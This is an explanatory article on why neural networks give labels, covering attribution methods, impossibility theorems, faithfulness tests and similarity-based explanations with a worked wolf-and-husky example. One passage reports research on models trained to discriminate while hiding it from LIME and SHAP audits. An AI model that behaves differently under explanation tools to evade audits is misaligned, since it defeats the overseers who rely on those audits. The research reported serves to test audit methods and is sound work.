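# Explaining why a neural network gave a label, and how far similarity to training examples goes

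## What is being asked when someone asks why a network gave a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky", with a score for each label on the list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers come from automatic training. No programmer wrote a rule that people could read to learn why a network labels a particular photograph "wolf". The field of explainable AI developed to explain such outputs, and it has many methods but little agreement on what those methods should produce. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, phrase the question as "Why did the neural network classify the input the way it did?" and acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as an explanation, or as a good one.

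A common answer is that the photograph looks like other photographs that people had already labelled "wolf". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a medical example in which a model classifies a tumour as malignant because "to the model it looks a lot like these other tumors". How good this answer is depends on how a classifier works and what the person asking wanted to know.

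### From picture to label

To a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford course on computer vision, uses the example of a colour picture of a cat that is 800 by 600 pixels, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel. All 1.44 million numbers can change when the camera moves, although the cat stays the same. There is no obvious way to write a rule by hand that turns such a grid into the label "cat".

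The simplest trainable classifier multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products, once for each label. For images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten possible labels, this takes 3,072 inputs and 30,720 weights, plus one constant per label. The total for a label is its logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. A neural network stacks many such steps, called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, then applies a nonlinear function to them, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Without that function, the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. An image's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it in an inner layer, usually the last one before the logits. Two photographs with very different pixels can have nearly the same embedding, and therefore nearly the same logits.

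The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Li and colleagues give an example of three labels with logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The powers are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and almost 0.

Training sets the weights using a collection of images that people have labeled. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech call these labels "ground truth", though their accuracy depends on how careful the annotators were. Training also uses a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. If the first of the three labels above is correct, the loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04. It would be zero if the network gave that label a probability of 1.

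Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss. In an example from *Regularization and Optimization* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), raising a weight from 0.34 to 0.3401 lowers the loss from 1.25347 to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5. The gradient is the list of slopes for all the weights. The program moves every weight slightly against its slope, by an amount that depends on a step size called the learning rate, and repeats the process. For large collections of images, each step uses only a small batch, commonly 32, 64 or 128 images.

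Once a neural network is trained, it computes a label using only its weights and the new picture, so an engineer could delete all the training images without changing how it runs. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which the Stanford course teaches first, stores every training image with its label, compares a new picture with each of them, and copies the label of the closest. "Because it is most like this one" simply describes how that program works. For a network, the same words can be true only in some less direct sense, because the training images affect the label only through the weights they shaped.

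### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the standard example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They fed each photograph through part of an existing Google network and trained a single layer on the output. On 60 other images, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Snow here is a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

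The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with the regions that had counted most for each label. This time, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. Although the sample is small and answering the same questions twice may account for some of the shift, the change is large.

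As a small example, suppose the last layer of a network receives two numbers per image, one for snow in the background and one for a pointed muzzle. There are four training images, labeled +1 for wolf and −1 for husky.

| Training image | Snow | Muzzle | Label | Change to the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 2 | 1 | +1 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Wolf B | 1 | 2 | +1 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Husky C | −1 | 1 | −1 | (0.2, −0.2) |
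| Husky D | −2 | 0 | −1 | (0.4, 0) |
| Sum | | | | (1.2, 0.4) |

With two labels, one logit z is enough. It equals the snow weight times the snow number plus the muzzle weight times the muzzle number. A positive z means wolf, and the probability of wolf is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the softmax output when husky's logit is fixed at zero. The loss for an image with label y is log(1 + e^(−yz)), and the total loss is the sum over the four images.

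Both weights start at zero, so every image starts with z = 0 and a probability of one half. At that point the gradient of an image's loss is −½ times its label times its pair of numbers. Summing over the four images:

−½ × [(2, 1) + (1, 2) − (−1, 1) − (−2, 0)] = −½ × (6, 2) = (−3, −1)

One step of size 0.4 against this gradient gives the weights:

(0, 0) − 0.4 × (−3, −1) = (1.2, 0.4)

The last column of the table splits that step into the part due to each image. Husky D raises the snow weight as much as wolf A does, because a husky on bare ground is also evidence that snow is a sign of wolves. After this step, all four training images are on the correct side of zero, with logits of 2.8, 2.0, −0.8 and −2.4, and the total loss drops from 2.77 to 0.64. Real training would take many more steps, but one is enough for this example.

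A new image has the numbers (1, 1), meaning some snow and a fairly pointed muzzle. Its logit is 1.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and its probability of being a wolf is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 0.83, and neither calculation uses Wolf A.

### Three questions in one

Someone who sees "wolf, 0.83" and asks why may want to know what in the picture made the difference. This question is about the input, with the weights held fixed, and it needs a contrast. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the point to classifiers by saying that "Why is this image categorized as A, not B?" is less ambiguous than "Why A?" In the miniature example, husky is the only alternative. In a classifier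 with a thousand labels, "why wolf rather than husky?" and "why wolf rather than bus?" would have quite different answers, so a method that ignores the alternative may answer a different question from the one asked.

Even with the contrast fixed, "made the difference" is a causal claim, and many methods do not measure causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of techniques that divide a prediction among the parts of its input, reports that most of them compute associations relative to some chosen reference data. The scores can predict the effect of removing the snow only if certain assumptions hold, and researchers rarely state them.

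The person may instead be asking what happened in training to make the network respond to snow in this way. The answer has to mention the four images (two wolves and two huskies), their labels, the starting weights and the step size. It can't be worked out from the final weights alone, because different training sets can produce the same weights. If the training set had held only one image, a wolf with the numbers (6, 2), the same step would have produced exactly the same weights, (1.2, 0.4). That network would respond to snow and muzzles in the same way and give the same output for every possible picture.

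People explaining a label can easily shift from discussing the input to discussing the training without noticing. Miller invents a conversation with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When asked why an image is a spider instead of a beetle, the program points to the animal's eight legs. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled "spider". Both replies are sensible, but the second is about the program's training, which happened before it received the picture.

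Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe separate literatures that assign credit to input features, to training data and to components inside the network. The last of these fills in the steps between picture and label. They argue that all three rely on the same few techniques, such as removing something and measuring the change. That seems right, but removing the snow from a picture and removing wolf A from the training set are different experiments and can have different results.

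Finally, the person may be asking what would justify the label, or make "wolf" the correct word for this animal. Neither the weights nor the training set can settle that. If the photograph shows a husky standing in snow, the arithmetic fully accounts for the logit of 1.6, but the label is still wrong. Miller treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. Lawyers tie justification more closely to explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, counts an explanation of the factors behind a decision as one part of its justification. That suits a court, where the reasons a judge gives are supposed to be the ones that decided the case. Miller's usage works better for classifiers, because evidence that justifies a label may have played no part in the output. A DNA test, for example, could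 justify "wolf" beyond doubt even though the network never used it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most explanations of a network's labels are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. Lipton contrasts them with transparency, where a person can follow how the model itself works. Post-hoc methods let engineers keep an accurate but opaque network and still offer people explanations. However, he points out that a procedure tuned to satisfy its audience may produce convincing but misleading explanations.

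*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. In the miniature example, most people would find "because of its pointed muzzle" a plausible reason for "wolf", but the muzzle supplied only 0.4 of the 1.6. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

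Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached any output. They also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

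They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so they want faithfulness measured by degree rather than judged as yes or no. Progress on measuring it this way has been slow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (thesis, November 2026) still calls it an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

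### A weak claim and a strong one

"It resembles the training examples" can mean either a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weak claim is that a label can always be traced to resemblance between the new input and the training examples. The strong claim is that once a label has been traced this way, there is no further reason for it.

The weak claim has mathematical support. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) showed that the output of a network trained in very small steps is approximately a sum over its training examples, each weighted partly by its similarity to the new input. Domingos describes the network's weights as "a superposition of the training examples". On this view, the weights match the new input against all the examples at once, so the network does not need to look them up. Domingos also doubts the common belief that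 deep networks discover new ways of representing their data. This doubt moves towards the strong claim but does not amount to it, because even if a network used only ready-made features, there could still be a fact about which of them decided a given label.

The strong claim treats an answer to the question about training as an answer to the question about the input. The new image at (1, 1) resembles wolf A at (2, 1) in its snow and muzzle. Someone told only that "it is like wolf A" cannot tell whether the snow or the muzzle mattered more, and so cannot say what the network would output for the same animal on grass. If there is a fact about that, and the list of similar examples leaves it out, the strong claim is false.

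The weak claim is harder to refute, partly because it is vague. Any two pictures are alike in some respect, so the claim has little content until someone specifies a measure of similarity. It must also account for the network's initial weights. In the miniature example these were zero and contributed nothing, but real networks usually start from random weights, and Domingos's sum includes a separate term for the untrained model's output.

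## Explaining a label by parts of the input

In the miniature example, the new image at (1, 1) has a logit of 1.6, of which snow contributes 1.2 and the muzzle 0.4. Feature attribution methods try to produce a similar split for any network, giving each part of the input a share of the output. For photographs, the result is usually a heat map in which the brightest regions have the largest shares.

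Even this simple split depends on a choice. It measures the new image against one with the numbers (0, 0), and researchers call such a reference point the baseline. In a network this simple, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value in the image and its value in the baseline. Other baselines give other shares:

| Baseline | Snow and muzzle | Logit | Share of snow | Share of muzzle | Total |
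|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average training image | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Husky D | (−2, 0) | −2.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Wolf B | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

All four rows are correct, because each divides up a different comparison. Snow makes up 90% of the difference between the new image and husky D, which stands on bare ground. Wolf B has the same amount of snow as the new image, so snow can't account for any difference between them. The average training image has a muzzle number of 1, like the new image, so the muzzle gets no share.

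If the shares have to add up to something, a baseline is necessary. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a network that outputs the same number, say 5, for every picture. No part of the picture affects the output, so every share should be zero, but then the shares can't add up to 5. They can only add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for some baseline.

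### Five methods

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient with respect to the input shows how sensitive an output is to each one. The component ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which an output f changes when pixel xᵢ changes slightly while the other pixels and the network's weights stay fixed. (Gradient descent instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights.) The output is usually the logit of one label, although someone asking "why wolf rather than bus?" can use the difference between two logits. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel, which takes very little computation but requires access to the weights.

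When an output levels off, its slope can make an input look less important than it is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). If x is the amount of snow, the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the snow as nearly irrelevant, even though removing all of it would lower the output by 0.993.

Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up slopes on the way from a baseline x′ to the picture x:

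IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program blends the two pictures in 20 to 300 steps, from the baseline to the input picture. It averages each pixel's slope over the steps, then multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed from the baseline to get the pixel's share. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from small numerical errors. In the snow example, they add up to the full 0.993.

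The disadvantages are the extra computation and the need for a baseline. Many programs use a black picture by default. A black pixel then gets a share of zero, because it is the same in the baseline and the input, so a husky's black nose would get no credit even if the network depended on it. A blurred copy of the picture or an average picture usually works better.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. The SHAP family of methods applies them to networks, with features as the players and the output as the payoff. Imagine starting with every feature absent and adding them one at a time. A feature's share is the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

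φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. In the miniature example with a baseline of zero, the order makes no difference and the shares are again 1.2 and 0.4. Order matters when features affect the output only in combination. If the output is x₁x₂ and both features equal 1, whichever arrives second raises the output from 0 to 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a share of one half.

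SHAP only requires running the network, but an exact calculation uses all 2ᵈ combinations of d features, which is over a million for 20 features. For photographs, programs therefore group the pixels into patches and try a sample of the combinations.

A harder problem is defining "absent", since a network needs a complete picture as input. One option is to fill the gaps with baseline values, but this can produce pictures unlike any in the training set. The other is to average over the values that usually occur with the features that are present. This keeps the pictures realistic but can give credit to features the network ignores. For example, if pointed muzzles usually appear with snow, seeing a pointed muzzle raises the expected amount of snow, so the muzzle gets some of the snow's credit even when its own weight is zero. Researchers still disagree about which option is better.

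LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used on their wolves and huskies, also works from outside the network. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and records the output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to those results by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The weights in g are the shares. They vary somewhat from run to run because the copies are random, and they also depend on the choice of π, for which there is no obviously right answer.

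Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, whose inner layers keep the spatial layout of the picture in a stack of grids, or feature maps. For each feature map Fᵏ, the program averages the slope of the label's logit y over all H × W positions, and uses the averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/HW) × Σ ∂y/∂Fᵏ(p, q)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖFᵏ)

Setting negative values to zero leaves only the evidence in favour of the label. Grad-CAM takes about as much compute as a gradient and needs no baseline, but its maps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last feature maps for a picture of 384 by 384 pixels are 12 by 12. The values also don't sum to a difference in output, and averaging the slopes over the whole grid can highlight places that did little to raise the logit.

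| Method | Needs | Cost for one picture | A reasonable choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | One pass forward, one back | The question is about very small changes |
| Integrated gradients | Weights, a baseline | 20 to 300 gradients | There is a natural baseline and the shares must add up |
| SHAP | Outputs, a stand-in for absent features | 2ᵈ combinations, or a sample | There are few features, as in a table of data |
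| LIME | Outputs, a way to blank out patches | One run per altered copy | The weights are unavailable and a rough account will do |
| Grad-CAM | Weights, convolutional layers | One pass forward, one back | Only the approximate location matters |

### The same share for networks that behave differently

People usually want these shares so they can predict things like whether a little less snow would make "wolf" less likely. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at such predictions unless the user knows something more about the network.

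The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same share it would get if its function were the whole network.

The setting must also meet three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range the user is asking about. Finally, for any behaviour the user has in mind within that range, the family of possible networks must include ones that behave that way there and match any piecewise linear function (one made of straight segments) elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero, meet this last condition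 if they are reasonably large.

Now suppose a user wants to tell apart two behaviours, such as an output that rises with snow and one that falls, for inputs close to the picture. Any rule for guessing from the share has one guaranteed success rate on networks whose output rises and another on networks whose output falls. Under the theorem's conditions, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

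An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the picture has a snow number of 1 and the baseline has 0. In network A, the output equals the snow number. In network B, the output rises steadily to 1.2 at a snow number of 0.8, then falls by 1 for each further unit of snow. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture, so every complete method gives snow a share of 1 in both. But a little more snow makes "wolf" more likely in A and less likely in B. The share depends on the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the picture, while the user wanted to know the slope at the picture. The gradient there is 1 in A and −1 in B, so it distinguishes the two networks.

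The same construction works for a share of zero, so a zero share doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, but the values alone can't support that conclusion.

Some later descriptions of the theorem are wrong. It does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, since integrated gradients has both properties. It also does not cover gradients or Grad-CAM, which aren't complete, or simple linear models, where all the usual methods recover the weights. The theorem is a worst-case result, which shows that networks like B exist but not how often training produces them.

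Bilodeau and colleagues tried to fill that gap with experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested 20 examples per dataset, changing one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables of data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing. However, the image features were single pixels, and people rarely use a heat map to learn about one pixel, so the experiments are weaker evidence against maps of whole regions. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

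### Features that occur together

A different impossibility result concerns features that usually appear together, such as snow and bare trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers three desirable properties of a ranking of features by their overall importance to a model. A ranking is faithful if it matches what the model depends on, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random start, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to shares adding up.

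If retraining can reverse which of two features a network depends on more, no ranking can always put one first, stay the same across retrained networks, and be right about each network. Suppose that one trained network depends more on snow and another, trained on the same pictures, depends more on bare trees. A ranking that puts one feature first and is the same for both networks is wrong about one of them. This is the full proof, which Caraker and colleagues also verified with the proof checker Lean.

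All of this assumes that such pairs of networks exist. The argument is that when two features carry nearly the same information and training has no built-in preference between them, chance decides which one a model uses more. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, though most of their measurements come from ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. They propose averaging the importance scores over about 25 retrained models and accepting ties between features that the average can't separate.

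This theorem is less of a problem for someone asking about one label from one network, because they don't need the ranking to stay the same when the network is retrained. A ranking can be faithful to that one network and still order every pair. But it would be a mistake to present that ranking as a fact about wolves and huskies, or about networks trained on those photographs in general.

### Tests of heat maps, and tests of the tests

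*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reviews several ways, developed between 2018 and 2022, to check whether heat maps reflect the network at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which ought to change any map that explains the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced much the same maps as before. Plain gradients and integrated gradients passed, and Grad-CAM had mixed results. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way.

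Planting a cue is more informative because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The wolf and husky classifier was a test of this kind, and LIME did reveal the snow. Bastings and colleagues inserted particular words into text as shortcuts, confirmed that the model used them, and checked whether each method ranked those words near the top. But Slack and colleagues showed that a planted cue can stay hidden. They trained models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the odd-looking altered copies that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations showed no discrimination. Because those models were built to deceive, the result is more a warning about audits than an estimate of how often ordinary explanations fail.

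Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because methods with different baselines measure different things, but it is still a problem for a doctor who has two maps of the same scan and no reason to prefer either.

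Deletion is a common way to measure which map is more faithful. A program removes parts of the picture, starting with those brightest on the map, and tracks how fast the network's confidence drops. Insertion starts from an empty picture and restores the brightest parts first. Studies from 2026 show that the results depend heavily on details of the procedure.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and removed patches in four different ways. Lower deletion scores are better. When they filled patches with black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.346, and removing patches in random order scored 0.355, so the maps barely beat chance. When they instead blocked the patches inside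 the network, which avoids using a replacement colour, both methods scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

Poolpol and colleagues found that the type of fill can decide whether the maps seem to work at all, probably because black rectangles make a scan so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapses wherever they are placed. They emphasise a smaller finding, that the ranking of methods changes with the fill. This is not very convincing at the top of the table, where the two leading methods swap places by a few thousandths, well within their confidence intervals. The network was also only 57% accurate, so the numbers may differ for more accurate networks.

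Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used one method, Grad-CAM, to compare two networks. Both learned to identify brain tumours from 3,064 MRI images of 233 patients. One had an extra training objective, which rewarded heat maps for moving with the picture when a program flipped or cropped it. In that network, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary network. The maps looked better, but the faithfulness measures were inconclusive:

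| Measure | Ordinary network | With extra objective | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Extra objective |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary network |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

The gaps are no bigger than the variation between the five splits of the data, and there was only one random seed, so it is safer to conclude that faithfulness didn't clearly improve than that the measures conflict. Both networks identified pituitary tumours correctly over 94% of the time, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Either Grad-CAM was highlighting the wrong places or the networks were using something other than the tumour. The second explanation is quite possible, because earlier research had shown that other parts of these images indicate the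 type of tumour.

Measures can also conflict for purely logical reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are sufficiency, which is how little the score drops when only the highlighted parts remain, and comprehensiveness, which is how much it drops when those parts are removed.

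Suppose a network gives a picture 0.7 points for snow on the left, the right or both, and 0.2 for a pointed muzzle. A picture with snow on both sides and a pointed muzzle scores 0.9. One explanation highlights the snow on the left. Keeping only that snow gives a score of 0.7, but removing it doesn't change the original score because there is still snow on the right. Another explanation highlights the muzzle. Keeping only the muzzle gives a score of 0.2, and removing it lowers the original score by 0.2. Sufficiency therefore favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness favours the second, even though both were measured correctly.

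Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the purpose of the explanation, which seems right. Sufficiency would suit someone looking for evidence strong enough to produce the label on its own, and comprehensiveness would suit someone looking for a single change that would alter the score.

### Changing the picture and running the network again

Defenders of feature attribution can accept most of these results. They reply that the failures come from vague questions, and that attributions are useful when someone asks a precise question and tests the answer directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this argument about baselines. It treats shares that change with the baseline as correct, unless the researcher hid the choice of baseline or presented the shares as the only possible ones.

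In the miniature example, the effect of snow can be tested directly by changing the snow number. Setting it to 0 lowers the logit from 1.6 to 0.4 and the probability of "wolf" from 0.83 to 0.60, so the label stays the same. Setting it to −1, the value for husky C, gives a logit of −0.8 and changes the label to "husky". Both are reasonable versions of the question "what if there were no snow?" Once the person asking has picked one, the answer is a fact about the network, and neither impossibility theorem rules out finding it.

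Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many trials it needs. Suppose that the output never changes faster than the feature does, and that the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which passes 90% after five trials, and there are no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, require about 20,000 trials.

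A photograph can be changed in too many ways to try them all, but an attribution can help choose which changes to try first by ranking the features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a simple check of whether the ranking is any good. The tester changes the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features by the same amount and counts how often the top-ranked one moves the output more.

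Some evidence suggests that predictions of this kind hold over a limited range. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares attributions for features inside language models with the effects of changing those features. For changes about as large as the features' normal maximum, nearly all the attributions had the right sign. At five times that size, most were very inaccurate. These were internal features rather than parts of images, but one would expect the same pattern from any method based on slopes.

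Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make the more basic objection that post-hoc methods assume the network contains a true share of the output for each part of the input, when most networks never compute such shares. They regard gradients as by-products that play no part in producing the output. This is a good reason not to read a heat map as a record of the network's calculations, but it doesn't undermine claims about sensitivity, because the effect of replacing snow with grass is real whether or not any number inside the network corresponds to it.

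Some researchers have proposed a network that calculates a coefficient for each pixel and adds up the results to get its output, so that the explanation is part of the calculation. One version classified simple shapes accurately, but its coefficients were hardly better than chance at showing where the shapes were. Even when the pixels' contributions do produce the output, they may not help a person understand why it makes sense.

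Heat maps have a similar limit. With careful testing, they can show where changes to a picture affect its label. If a heat map has a bright patch at the bottom of a wolf photograph, and replacing that part of the photograph changes the network's output, that is good evidence that the region matters. But the patch alone doesn't show whether the network responds to snow, pale colours or smooth textures. Telling these apart requires more pictures, such as a wolf on white sand. The patch also doesn't show why pale ground would raise the score for "wolf" and not for "husky". The reason lies in the training images and can't be found by changing the new picture.

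## Explaining a label by similar training examples

One way to look for the reason a network gave a label is to show people similar training images. Someone who sees the label "wolf" beside three training photographs of wolves, all standing in snow, may notice the snow without any heat map. Researchers call this a nearest-neighbour or similarity-based explanation, and the method is older than modern deep learning. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues on using past cases to explain models that do not compare new inputs with past cases.

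The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose how to represent each image as a list of numbers.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two lists are.
3. Find the training images that score highest against the new image.
4. Show them with their labels.

The number of images to show is a matter of judgement. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the same problem for text, tries sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples. The first two steps matter more because they determine what "similar" means.

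### Choosing a space and a measure

The simplest representation is the raw pixels, which don't involve the network. The last-layer embedding is a more natural choice, because it is the only input to the network's final step. A third option is to join the outputs of all the layers into one long list.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) used different layers of a small convolutional network to find the training images most similar to a picture of a blue car. Early layers returned pictures with the same blue and white colours. Middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the deepest layers returned some vehicles that looked quite different from the original. Which training images count as most similar depends on the layer, so an explanation that leaves out the layer is incomplete.

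Another option is to represent each image by the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. Two images are then similar if a training step on each would move the weights in much the same direction.

Common measures are the distance between two lists, their dot product (multiply matching numbers and add up the results) and their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists. In the miniature example, the new image at (1, 1) compares with the training images as follows:

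| Training image | Snow and muzzle | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Wolf B | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Husky C | (−1, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky D | (−2, 0) | 3.2 | −2 | −0.71 |

The two wolves tie on every measure, but the network gives snow a weight of 1.2 and muzzles a weight of 0.4. One remedy is to multiply each number in the embedding by its weight before comparing images. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes this step as part of an earlier method. The new image becomes (1.2, 0.4), wolf A becomes (2.4, 0.4) and wolf B becomes (1.2, 0.8). Wolf B is now a third as far from the new image as wolf A is, because wolf B and the new image have the same amount of snow.

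### Splitting a logit among the training images

The most similar training images are not always the ones that contribute most to a logit. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate each image's contribution if training includes a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Training then minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of those squared weights. Once it has converged, the slope with respect to the last-layer weights w is zero:

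(1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂w + 2λw = 0

Here n is the number of training images and Lᵢ is the loss on image i. The logit for that image is zᵢ = w · fᵢ, where fᵢ is its embedding, so ∂Lᵢ/∂w equals (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) fᵢ. Rearranging gives the weights as a sum of training embeddings:

w = Σ αᵢfᵢ, where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ

The logit of a new image with embedding f is therefore

z = w · f = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Each term is a training image's weight αᵢ times its similarity to the new image. For the "wolf" logit, αᵢ is positive for wolves and negative for everything else. αᵢ is close to zero for training images that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty, and large in magnitude for those the network gets wrong.

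If training on the four miniature images runs to convergence with λ = 1/8, the weights are about (0.98, 0.20) and the new image's logit is 1.17:

| Training image | Weight αᵢ | Dot product with new image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 0.105 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Wolf B | 0.203 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Husky C | −0.314 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky D | −0.124 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | | 1.17 |

Wolf B contributes twice as much as wolf A, although both are equally similar to the new image, because the network assigns a lower probability to wolf B's label. Husky D contributes 0.25 because the new image is so unlike it. Many real networks have no negative numbers in their last embedding, and in those networks a husky can only lower the score for "wolf" or leave it unchanged.

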